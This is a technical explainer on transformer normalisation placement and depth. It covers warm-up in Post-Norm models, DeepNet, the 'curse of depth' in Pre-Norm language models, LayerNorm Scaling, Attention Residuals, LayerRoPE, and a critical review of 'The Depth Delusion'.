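Developers usually train Post-Norm transformers with learning-rate warm-up, which starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it steadily. For the first T steps, the rate at step t is

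learning rate = maximum rate × t / T

Xiong and colleagues tested how much warm-up matters on a small German-to-English translation task with about 153,000 training pairs. With 4,000 warm-up steps, a Post-Norm model reached a BLEU score of about 34. Without warm-up, its best score with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, was 8.45. With 500 warm-up steps, it scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005, but only 2.77 at 0.001.

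They argue that the gradients near the output are so large at the start that a high learning rate makes training unstable. Warm-up keeps the steps small during this period. In support of this, they found that the gradients were very small after warm-up, when the model could tolerate a high rate. A constant low rate of 0.0001 also reduced the problem, but training was much slower.

Pre-Norm models did not need warm-up. On the same task, one trained without it also scored about 34, and after nine passes through the data it had nearly matched what the Post-Norm model reached after 15. In a test with BERT-base, the Pre-Norm version trained without warm-up at a starting learning rate of 0.0003, where the Post-Norm version diverged. The Pre-Norm version took 500,000 steps to reach a validation loss similar to the one the Post-Norm version reached in 700,000 at its usual rate of 0.0001. Part of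 that speed-up may come directly from the higher learning rate, which only the Pre-Norm version could use.

Other researchers attributed the need for warm-up to Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Early in training, this estimate rests on few samples and can be badly wrong. An optimiser called RAdam corrects for this, and Xiong and colleagues confirmed that it could train their Post-Norm model without warm-up. But they also found that plain gradient descent, which makes no such estimate, needed warm-up too. Without it, the model's BLEU score was barely above zero after 15 passes through the data. Adam's early estimates may make the problem worse, but they can't be the whole cause.

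The size of the gradients may not be the direct cause either. Adam rescales each weight's step, which largely evens out differences in gradient size between layers. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes another possible cause, called the amplification effect. At the start of training, Post-Norm models depend more heavily than Pre-Norm models on the outputs of their parts, Fᵢ(xᵢ), so the same small changes to the weights shift their final output further.

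A rough calculation shows how this grows with depth. In a Post-Norm model, each part supplies a fixed share of the vector it passes on, so the total effect of small, independent weight changes, measured as a variance, grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts. In a Pre-Norm model, the first part supplies a large share of the residual stream, but part i supplies only about 1/i of it, so the total grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Going from 48 parts to 96 doubles the total in the Post-Norm model but raises it by only about 15% in the Pre-Norm one.

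This helps to explain why very deep Post-Norm models are unstable, but BERT-xlarge was no deeper than BERT-large. Xiong and colleagues' bounds don't directly explain its failure, since they grow with width in the same way for Post-Norm and Pre-Norm models. The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Adam's early steps change each weight by about the same amount in a wide model as in a narrow one. Each output of a matrix is a sum over all its inputs, so if the weight changes all push an output in the same direction, the same step can move it twice as far when the width doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. The scaling rule in *Tensor Programs V* addresses this problem.

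If BERT-xlarge failed for this reason, Pre-Norm may have helped by tolerating a higher learning rate. The BERT-base experiment is consistent with this, but testing it would require training both designs with 1.3 billion parameters at several learning rates.

### Repairs that keep Post-Norm

Some researchers tried to stabilise Post-Norm instead of replacing it. One reason, given in *GradInit* (2021), is that Post-Norm models tend to outperform Pre-Norm ones when they train successfully. The instability occurs mostly at the start of training, so several fixes changed the initial weights.

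An early method called FixUp removed normalisation and used carefully scaled initial weights to keep the residual stream under control. This reduced quality somewhat. On the German-to-English task, *GradInit* lists a BLEU score of 34.5 for FixUp, against 35.6 for a standard Post-Norm model trained with warm-up and RAdam.

Admin, the initialisation that later allowed Liu, Liu and Han to train their 48-layer and 384-layer models, kept the normalisation. It multiplies the vector on the skip path by a set of weights before adding the part's output:

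xᵢ₊₁ = Norm(wᵢ × xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ))

Admin runs the untrained model on some data and measures how much the outputs of its parts vary. It then makes wᵢ larger where the earlier parts contribute more in total. Each part's output starts as a smaller share of the sum, as in a Pre-Norm model, so small weight changes have less effect on the final output. Training can then adjust wᵢ along with the other weights.

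*GradInit* rescales a model's initial weights without changing its architecture. Before training, it searches for a scaling factor for each weight matrix that minimises the loss after the first optimiser step, while limiting the size of the gradient. With these initial weights, the original Post-Norm transformer trained without warm-up on the translation task. Since the model's expressiveness was unchanged, its earlier failure without warm-up came from its initial weights and the size of its first steps.

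In 2022, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft introduced DeepNet, which replaced Admin's measurements with a fixed formula:

xᵢ₊₁ = Norm(α × xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ))

For a model with a single stack of N layers, α = (2N)^(1/4). DeepNet also multiplies the initial weights of the feed-forward matrices, and of the value and output matrices in the attention parts, by β = (8N)^(−1/4). Encoder-decoder models use slightly different constants. With 24 layers, α is 2.63 and β is 0.27, and with 1,000 layers, α is 6.69 and β is 0.11. A deeper model therefore gives more weight to the existing vector and starts with smaller contributions from each part.

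Wang and colleagues chose these values to limit how far one training step can move the model's output, whatever its depth. The formula also keeps the gradient from shrinking much. During backpropagation, the skip path multiplies the gradient by α and the normalisation divides it by slightly more than α, so the two nearly cancel. Under Xiong and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, the route that skips every part keeps about 99% of the gradient through 24 layers, compared with less than 1% in the standard Post-Norm model. DeepNet made it possible to train Post-Norm transformers with up to 1,000 layers.

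Most developers of large language models adopted Pre-Norm instead, because it was stable without these constants. In Pre-Norm, the residual stream grows from layer to layer. This keeps gradients small, but it also makes each later layer's output a smaller share of the total, so the later layers can have little effect.

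## Language models whose later layers contribute little

In many Pre-Norm language models, the later layers change the predictions very little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They found it in several model families, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, where nearly half of the layers were less effective than expected. Weak layers waste computation without making a model worse than a shallower one, but in very deep models, extra layers can raise the loss.

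### How the residual stream outgrows its layers

Suppose a token's vector starts with variance one across its entries, and each layer adds an independent vector with variance one. The variances of independent vectors add up, so the token's vector has variance l + 1 after layer l. Layer 10 therefore contributes 1/11 of the vector's variance at that point, or 9.1%, and layer 100 contributes 1/101, or 1.0%.

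The next layer normalises the residual stream, so only the change in its direction matters. Independent vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so layer 10 turns the stream by about 18 degrees and layer 100 by about 6.

The derivative of a later layer also approaches the identity matrix, which is the derivative of a layer that does nothing. A Pre-Norm part has the derivative I + F′N, where the normalisation term N divides by the standard deviation of the stream. In the example, the standard deviation is 3.2 at layer 10 and 10 at layer 100, so F′N is about a third as large at layer 100 if the weights are the same size in both layers.

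Sun and colleagues derived a bound that allows faster growth. They assumed that the vectors and weights in every layer are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that attention spreads its weights about evenly over the tokens. Their calculation nevertheless lets each layer's output correlate with the stream it joins, which speeds up the growth. Write s(l) for the standard deviation of the stream entering layer l. Up to constant factors, they found

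s(l)² = s(1)² × (1 + 1/s(1)) × (1 + 1/s(2)) × … × (1 + 1/s(l − 1))

From this they concluded that the variance after L layers grows at least in proportion to L and at most exponentially. They also bounded the derivative of the last layer's output with respect to the first layer's input by a product of factors of the form 1 + A/s(l) + B/s(l)², where A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach one so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit at any depth. If the variance grows linearly, the product keeps rising with depth.

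The paper's abstract describes the variance as growing exponentially, but the proof gives exponential growth only as an upper limit. If the weights have a fixed size, a layer with a normalised input produces an output of limited length, so it can lengthen the residual stream by at most a fixed amount. The variance therefore grows at most with the square of the depth. Exponential growth would require later layers to produce larger and larger outputs, and then their share of the stream would not shrink.

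Training can enlarge the later layers' weights. In a Pre-Norm model with 130 million parameters, Sun and colleagues saw the variance in the deeper layers rise sharply after 2,000 training steps and reach 175 in the last layer, while the early layers stayed stable. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that larger weights could make up for the growing stream. But most developers train with weight decay, which counteracts this by shrinking the weights a little at each step. In Llama 3.1 70B, also a Pre-Norm model, the layers' outputs seemed to grow more slowly than the stream.

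### Removing and skipping layers

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from trained models, without retraining them, and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the Pre-Norm models, removing a single layer after the 18th usually had little effect on the score, and sometimes raised it. Removing early layers did much more damage. The pattern was reversed in BERT-large, a Post-Norm model tested on SQuAD, where early layers were dispensable but late ones were important.

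They also measured the distance between the vectors entering different layers, defined as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B, this distance fell below 0.2 after the 18th layer. Nearly half of the layers in Qwen3-8B were within 0.2 of the layer before, and the distance approached zero over the last third of LLaMA2-13B.

BERT-large differs from these models in many other ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. They followed a comparison in *Mix-LN* (2024), which had already attributed ineffective late layers to Pre-Norm. Removing most of the layers after the first did little harm in the Pre-Norm model, whereas in the Post-Norm model the early layers were dispensable. This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation affects which layers contribute little, at least in small models.

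*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares Pre-Norm models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. The layers of the deeper models were less useful on average and easier to swap with one another.

Other kinds of model mostly fit the pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping late layers also has little effect in most protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. In one protein model, ESM3, however, the weakest layers were mainly the earliest. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, Sun and colleagues found weak late layers only in the part that handles language. In the part that handles images, all layers mattered about equally. The type of data or the training task may therefore affect how much the later layers contribute.

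A layer can also seem dispensable because the test is too easy. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score but made it worse at mathematics, so they ran most of their tests on mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Those outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second. But layers in both halves mattered about equally for predicting the current token.

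By contrast, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text, then measuring the effect on the tokens after it. They also applied the model's final prediction step to the residual stream after each layer, a method called the logit lens. From about the middle of the model, these early predictions moved steadily towards the final one. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities of the next token without computing much that later tokens can reuse.

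A model's effective depth, the number of layers that noticeably change its prediction, depends on which effects we count. Llama 3.1 70B uses nearly all of its layers if we count effects on the current token, but about half if we count only effects on later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues found that later layers were about as important for harder problems as for easier ones. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the smaller and shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But the pattern only shows which layers match best,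 so the larger model may still compute some things that the smaller one doesn't.

Pre-Norm is probably not the only reason later layers contribute little. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. They used more of their layers on the answer when they were not also trained to predict the question, whose text is mostly unpredictable. Some late layers in ordinary language models may therefore be estimating the probabilities of uncertain text. Extra depth still has some value. Across 132 open models, deeper ones generally scored higher, and depth still predicted performance after the group controlled for other aspects of size.

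### Scaling down each layer's input

To make later layers more effective, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of each attention and feed-forward part in layer l by √l. The first layer's input is unchanged, layer 4's is divided by two and layer 25's by five. The method adds no parameters or settings to tune. The table gives its results for Llama-style models, with the difference in loss calculated from the perplexities.

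| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-Norm perplexity | Perplexity with LayerNorm Scaling | Reduction in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.037 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.074 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.073 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.080 |

In a separate series of models, each trained on 20 billion tokens, the method also helped at every size from 60 million to 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9 on seven tests with the method and 43.0 without it.

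At 7 billion parameters, the model with LayerNorm Scaling reached a lower training loss than the ordinary Pre-Norm model. Dividing the learned gains in layer l of the ordinary model by √l would reproduce LayerNorm Scaling exactly, so the ordinary model's higher loss points to an optimisation failure.

However, dividing some of the initial weights by a factor that grows with depth, as Shoeybi and colleagues did in Megatron-LM, achieves part of the same gain. It lowered the perplexity of the 130-million-parameter model from 26.73 to 26.04, about 70% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling. At 250 million parameters, it achieved about 60%. Combining the two methods was slightly worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone, so the group recommends leaving out the initial-weight scaling.

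Sun and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods at each model size, which may have put Pre-Norm at a disadvantage. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, tuned the rate separately for each method on models with 58 to 554 million parameters, then extrapolated the best rates to 1.3 billion. At that size, LayerNorm Scaling still did better than Pre-Norm, averaging 50.9% accuracy on eight tests against 48.0%.

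It is less clear why the method works. In the earlier example, suppose that each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. Layer l then adds a variance of 1/l instead of 1, and the stream's variance after 100 layers is only about 6.2. Layer 100 adds 0.01, which is 0.16% of the total, compared with 1.0% without the scaling. The scaling slows the stream's growth, but it shrinks the later layers' outputs even more, so at the start of training these layers contribute a smaller share than they would without it.

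Any increase in the later layers' contribution must therefore develop during training, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that removing late layers from their 130-million-parameter model did more harm with LayerNorm Scaling than without it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such increase in contribution in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Changes to later layers had smaller effects in the models with LayerNorm Scaling than in the ordinary models, which suggests that the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers.

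The method may instead work by making training more stable. When a layer's inputs are smaller, a given change in its weights moves its output less, which would allow a higher learning rate. Srivastava and Kanan found that the best rate for LayerNorm Scaling was twice that for Pre-Norm in models with 134 to 554 million parameters. They also found that training largely reverses the scaling. In a 24-layer model, the fixed factor cuts the last layer's input to 20% of its usual size, but the learned gains grew to compensate. The combined multiplier for the attention parts never fell below about 75% of its value in the first layer. The scaling may therefore matter more during training than in the finished model.

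### From 48 to 512 layers

Srivastava and Kanan ran a harder test in October 2026. They trained narrow Llama-style models with 48, 96, 192, 256, 384 and 512 layers on C4, a large collection of web text. Every model had a width of 128, so the parameter count grew only with depth, from 18 million to 111 million. Each trained for up to 20,000 steps, or 2.6 billion tokens.

They compared six designs: Pre-Norm, Post-Norm, LayerNorm Scaling, Peri-Norm, DeepNet and their own method, LayerRoPE. Peri-Norm normalises both the input and the output of each part, as in x + Norm(F(Norm(x))). DeepNet is the Post-Norm variant built to train with up to 1,000 layers. LayerRoPE adjusts the size of each part's input and output according to its depth.

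In the main comparison, all six designs used a learning rate of 0.001. Srivastava and Kanan trained each model with two random seeds at depths up to 384 layers and one seed at 512. They then searched for the best learning rate for each design at each depth, using one seed.

| Design | Same learning rate for all | Best rate for each design and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm | Diverged from 192 layers | Trained up to 256 layers, much worse at 384, diverged at 512 |
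| Peri-Norm | Worse beyond 96 layers | Still worse beyond 96 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Worse beyond 96 layers | Still worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-Norm | Stopped improving after 256 layers, worse at 512 | Higher loss than LayerRoPE at every depth |
| DeepNet | Improved at every depth, but with a much higher loss than LayerRoPE | Higher loss than LayerRoPE at every depth |
| LayerRoPE | Improved almost steadily and reached the lowest loss | Lowest loss at every depth |

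When extra layers raised the loss, optimisation probably failed. The deeper models had the capacity to closely match the shallower ones, and they trained on a small part of C4 without repeating it, which makes overfitting an unlikely cause.

The search over learning rates showed that Post-Norm failed at 192 and 256 layers because the rate was too high. The failures of Peri-Norm and LayerNorm Scaling seem more fundamental, because no learning rate removed them. The evidence against Pre-Norm is weaker, since its loss rose only at 512 layers, with a single seed, and Srivastava and Kanan don't list it among the designs that still broke down after tuning.

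DeepNet's steady improvement shows that a design can scale well with depth without being the best at any particular depth. In the main comparison, Srivastava and Kanan used the constant meant for 32 layers in DeepNet models of every depth. The constants meant for the actual depths led to a higher loss at the same learning rate, so this choice did not disadvantage DeepNet.

LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-Norm look much better at ordinary depths. Srivastava and Kanan also trained wider models on C4, including one with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers and one with 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They trained the smaller model on 107 billion tokens, with a learning rate chosen for each method, and the larger one on 11.7 billion tokens, with the same learning rate for all methods.

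| Design | Average accuracy, 1.3 billion parameters | Loss, 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | 48.0% | 2.545 |
| Peri-Norm | 51.6% | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9% | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 2.377 |

Post-Norm did not converge properly at either size. LayerNorm Scaling beat Pre-Norm at both, as Sun and colleagues had found. This is compatible with the results in which LayerNorm Scaling failed, because those models had at least 192 layers and the models it helped had no more than 32.

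The fixed factor 1/√l may explain the difference. It reduces a layer's input to 18% of its normal size at layer 32 and to 4% at layer 512. In the simple example, it cuts layer 512's share from 0.19% to 0.025%. A factor that improves stability in a 32-layer model could therefore leave the last layers of a 512-layer model with almost no influence.

The narrow models also have far from normal proportions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model is 128 times as wide as it is deep, while the deepest narrow model is four times as deep as it is wide. With only 128 numbers to hold what 512 layers compute, narrow models may fail in ways that wider ones would not. The experiment shows that stable training at 24 or 32 layers doesn't guarantee stability at several hundred, but it can't show at what depth a wide model would start to do worse.

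### Damping, bypassing or widening the stream

LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-Norm are both meant to limit how fast the residual stream grows. Peri-Norm normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so a sublayer can add an unusually large vector only if its learned gain is large. Google's Gemma 2 and Zhipu's GLM-4 use this design.

Other researchers object to the sum itself. A Pre-Norm layer receives the total of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of one. It can't pick out the output of layer 3, for example, once dozens of other layers have added theirs. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced this sum with a weighted average that each part of the model chooses for itself. Let v₀ be the token's initial vector and vᵢ the output of part i. The input to part l is then

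a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + aₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where each weight aᵢ is proportional to exp(wₗ · Norm(vᵢ)) and the weights sum to one. The vector wₗ is a learned parameter that acts like an attention query. It is the same for every token, but the weights differ between tokens because the outputs do. Normalising vᵢ when computing the scores stops a large output from attracting a high weight through its size alone.

With 100 earlier vectors and equal scores, each vector gets a weight of 1%. If one score is 4.6 higher than the others, its vector gets about half the total weight. A late layer can therefore recover an early output almost undiluted. The weighted average also can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so the input doesn't keep growing with depth.

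This design is at least as expressive as Pre-Norm. If every wₗ is zero, all weights are equal, and each part receives the average of the earlier outputs instead of their sum. Each part then normalises its input, which removes this difference in scale, so the model computes exactly what a Pre-Norm model would. Other values of wₗ allow different mixtures for different tokens. An improvement from this design could therefore come from greater expressiveness as well as easier training, unlike the gains from LayerNorm Scaling.

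The disadvantage is that the model has to store the outputs of all its earlier layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-parameter model, reports that a simple implementation would have tripled the memory for stored activations during training. To use less memory, the Kimi Team proposed a version that divides the layers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group. Later layers then select among the group totals. With about eight groups, this version kept most of the benefit and matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 25% more computation. The team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than the ordinary design on every test they ran.

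Moonshot has since used Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the method adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model, and gives small but consistent improvements. The AliceAI model also uses the lower-overhead version, with four layers in each group. The method may make depth more worthwhile. In *Attention Residuals (AttnRes)*, jianyuh (2026) notes that the best models with Attention Residuals were deeper and narrower than the best ordinary ones, for the same computation and number of parameters.

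DeepCrossAttention, which Google researchers presented in 2025, similarly combines the outputs of earlier layers, using learned weights and attention across layers. Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections* reports that models using it reached the same quality up to three times faster, with a negligible increase in parameters. These savings can't be compared directly with those of Attention Residuals, because the two groups used different baselines.

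Hyper-Connections keep several residual streams for each token instead of one. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them. As Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals*, this differs from choosing among the outputs of earlier layers, because the model mixes vectors that exist at the same depth.

Unrestricted mixing can be unstable. If it made the streams 10% larger at each of 64 layers, they would end up about 450 times as large. A later version, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections, restricts the mixing so that it preserves the size of the signal. DeepSeek V4 uses this version, as does GLM-5.3-Flash, with four streams.

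Srivastava and Kanan reject the assumption that the stream should stop growing. In most of the 16 open models they examined, they found that the learned gains before or after the feed-forward parts change steadily with depth, in both size and direction. They interpret this pattern as encoding a layer's position in the model, much as transformers encode a token's position in the text. The pattern was not clear in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B.

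LayerRoPE builds this code into the architecture. Instead of learning separate gains for every layer, the model learns one shared vector of gains for each of four places, the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. In layer l, it multiplies the shared vector by

e^α × l^β

where α and β are learned numbers, and also rotates pairs of its entries by an angle that depends on l. With α = 0 and β = −0.5, the multiplier is 1/√l, the same as in LayerNorm Scaling. An ordinary model could achieve the same effect by changing the weight matrices next to the gains, so LayerRoPE does not make the model more expressive. Its lower loss must come from easier training or better generalisation.

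In the language models, β started at −0.5 in all four places. During training at 1.3 billion parameters, the input multipliers continued to fall with depth, but the output multipliers came to rise with depth and were 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first. The stream ended with 4 times the variance of an ordinary Pre-Norm model and 14 times that of a model with LayerNorm Scaling. Even so, LayerRoPE had the lowest loss.

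This is strong evidence that a large residual stream is not harmful in itself. It is consistent with the basic account of the curse of depth, in which a later layer contributes little because its output is small relative to the stream. Larger outputs from later layers can correct this. In the simple example, if layer l adds a variance of l instead of 1, the stream's variance after 100 layers is about 5,050, and layer 100 contributes 2.0% of it, twice its original share.

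An ablation suggests that LayerRoPE's scaling matters more than its rotation. In a Peri-Norm model with 134 million parameters, LayerRoPE lowered the loss by 0.047 nats. Scaling alone lowered it by 0.037 nats, and rotation alone by 0.019. At this size, the standard deviation of each method's loss across seeds was at most 0.016 nats.

Srivastava and Kanan estimate that LayerRoPE reaches the loss of their 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model with 3.4 times less computation. But they trained these models without weight decay or gradient clipping (which limits the size of each update). Developers of large models commonly use both, so the saving could differ in practice. Srivastava and Kanan also did not compare LayerRoPE with Attention Residuals, DeepCrossAttention or Hyper-Connections. The largest model tested with LayerRoPE so far has 6.7 billion parameters, whereas Attention Residuals already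 work in a model more than 400 times that size.

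## A 7-billion-parameter model with 64 layers against one with 32

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argued that Pre-Norm language models of ordinary proportions can also be too deep. At about 7 billion parameters, their 64-layer model ended with a loss of 2.417 nats, while a wider 32-layer model reached 2.298. They concluded that every width has a critical depth beyond which adding layers raises the loss, and that GPT-3 and Llama are several times too deep. However, they trained all their models with the same learning rate, and the best rate depends on both width and depth.

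### Thirty models on one dataset

Fahim and Karim trained 30 Pre-Norm transformers with 27 million to 7 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, academic text and code. They trained each of the 18 smaller models on 6.4 billion tokens. Seven of these had a width of 512.

| Layers (width 512) | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 million | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64 million | 3.793 |
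| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 million | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The higher loss at 24 layers is due to either optimisation failure or chance. A lack of expressiveness cannot explain it, because a 24-layer model can compute any function that a 16-layer model of the same width can. Overfitting is also ruled out, because no model saw the same text twice.

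It is hard to rule out chance as the cause of the gap, because each model was trained only once. The gap is 0.033 nats, which is smaller than the difference Kaplan and colleagues saw between seeds in a much smaller model. Fahim and Karim used the same random seed throughout and attributed all differences to the models' shapes, but models of different depths start from different random weights even with the same seed.

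The losses also don't form a clean U. Going from 24 layers to 32 removed most of the increase, leaving the 32-layer model only 0.006 nats behind the best one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports a similar bump in models trained for only 2,000 steps. These models mix attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. At a width of 1,024, the training loss rose from 4.140 to 4.164 between 8 and 16 layers, but the 32-layer model had the lowest loss, at 4.096. A rise between two neighbouring depths is therefore weak evidence of a critical depth.

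In the 12 larger models, Fahim and Karim made the deeper models narrower to keep the number of parameters about the same.

| Size | Layers | Width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 2.534 |
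| 3 billion | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 3 billion | 56 | 2,176 | 2.585 |
| 3 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 2,816 | 2.417 |

These curves are smoother and the gaps are larger, so the gaps are less likely to be due to chance. But the nesting argument doesn't apply, because a narrow model can't in general reproduce a wider one. The 64-layer model may have trained badly, or its width of 2,816 may have limited what it could compute.

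The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the 64-layer model. In the main text it has a width of 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters, fewer than the 32-layer model. In an appendix it has a width of 2,896 and 7.08 billion parameters, more than the 32-layer model, and the extra parameters are called "zombies" that don't learn. But by the paper's own formula for counting parameters, the 64-layer model has about 6.4 billion at the first width and 6.7 billion at the second. The same formula gives 6.9 billion for the 32-layer model, so the deeper model was probably the smaller one.

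The amount of training is also unclear. Fahim and Karim state that the largest runs used up to 140 billion tokens, but their log lists about 67,000 steps for each 7-billion-parameter model, which is only 18 billion tokens at the stated batch size.

### Two formulas for the critical depth

Fahim and Karim explain the losses by gradients that fade on their way back to the early layers. They write the size of the gradient at layer l of a model with D layers as

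gradient at layer l ≈ gradient at layer D × e^(−(D − l)/τ)

The persistence length τ is the number of layers over which the gradient falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its size, and it grows with the width W. The critical depth is the depth at which the first layer's gradient is 37% of the last layer's, so it is about equal to τ. Early layers with weak gradients would learn slowly, so they would use parameters and computation without contributing much.

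To connect this with the loss, they add a penalty to the usual terms for model size and data:

penalty = (γ / W^μ) × (D − D_crit) / D_crit

Here γ and μ are fitted constants, and the penalty is zero for models no deeper than D_crit. From the losses of their models, they estimated that

D_crit ≈ 2.43 × ln W

This gives 15 layers at a width of 512, close to the best depth in the first table. But when they measured gradients after 1,000 training steps at widths from 256 to 1,536, they got a different formula:

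τ ≈ 2.06 × W^0.44

The two formulas should agree if vanishing gradients determine the critical depth, but they differ by a factor of two at a width of 512 and by more at larger widths.

| Model | Width | Actual layers | Limit from losses | Limit from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of width 512 | 512 | 16 | 15 | 32 |
| Best 3-billion-parameter model | 2,432 | 40 | 19 | 64 |
| Deeper 7-billion-parameter model | 2,816 | 64 | 19 | 68 |
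| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 22 | 109 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 23 | 130 |
| PaLM | 18,432 | 118 | 24 | 155 |

GPT-3, PaLM and Llama are too deep only according to the logarithmic formula. Under the formula fitted to the gradients, all three are within their depth limits, and so is the 64-layer model meant to demonstrate the problem.

The logarithmic formula also conflicts with the losses of the larger models. The best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, about twice the formula's limit for its width. At 1 billion parameters, the 48-layer model is far over its limit, but its loss is slightly lower than that of the 12-layer model, which is within its limit. The fitted model of the loss is typically off by 0.113 nats, almost as much as the gap in loss between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

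Fahim and Karim use the same framework to derive that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is the training compute. They assume that the model is below its critical depth, so the penalty is zero. The remaining terms depend on depth and width only through the number of parameters, so they can't determine which shape is best.

### Do gradients fade towards the early layers?

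Other measurements of Pre-Norm models don't show this fading. Xiong and colleagues found that gradients were about the same size in every layer at the start of training. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) measured gradients early in the training of a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter language model and found the opposite pattern, with much larger gradients in the early layers than in the later ones. They added three normalisation steps to each layer to even out the gradients, which lowered the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 12.21 to 11.94.

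This fits the structure of Pre-Norm, which has a skip path that *SiameseNorm* (2026) calls a "gradient highway". That paper and the work on the curse of depth both locate the weakness of deep Pre-Norm models in their later layers, whereas Fahim and Karim locate it in the early ones.

Their theoretical argument doesn't establish fading either. They start from the claim that each layer multiplies the gradient by at most 1 + σ/√W, where σ is a constant. The product of these bounds grows with every layer, so it limits how much the gradient can grow but doesn't show that the gradient shrinks. The fading they measured may still be real, since they looked later in training than the other groups.

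Even so, it would probably do little harm. By their gradient formula, the first layer of the 64-layer model gets about 40% of the last layer's gradient. Fahim and Karim trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and Adam largely cancels such differences in size. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change either, because signal and noise shrink together. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already concluded that uneven gradients are not the root cause of unstable training, and blamed the amplification effect instead.

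### One learning rate for every shape

A poorly chosen learning rate could produce gaps as large as those in *The Depth Delusion*. Fahim and Karim used a peak rate of 0.0003 for all 30 models. Their appendix lists a search over three rates, but only at 16 layers, where the loss was 3.11 at 0.0001, 3.05 at 0.0003 and 3.15 at 0.0006. Doubling the rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006 thus raised the loss by 0.10 nats, which is three times the gap between 16 and 24 layers at width 512 and most of the gap between 32 and 64 layers at 7 billion parameters.

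The best learning rate can vary widely with model size. Shleifer and colleagues tuned the rate for ordinary Pre-Norm models and settled on 0.003 at 125 million parameters, 0.001 at 355 million and 0.0006 at 1.3 billion. At 355 million parameters, the rate that Fahim and Karim used gave a perplexity of 15.41 and the tuned rate gave 14.85, a difference in loss of 0.037 nats.

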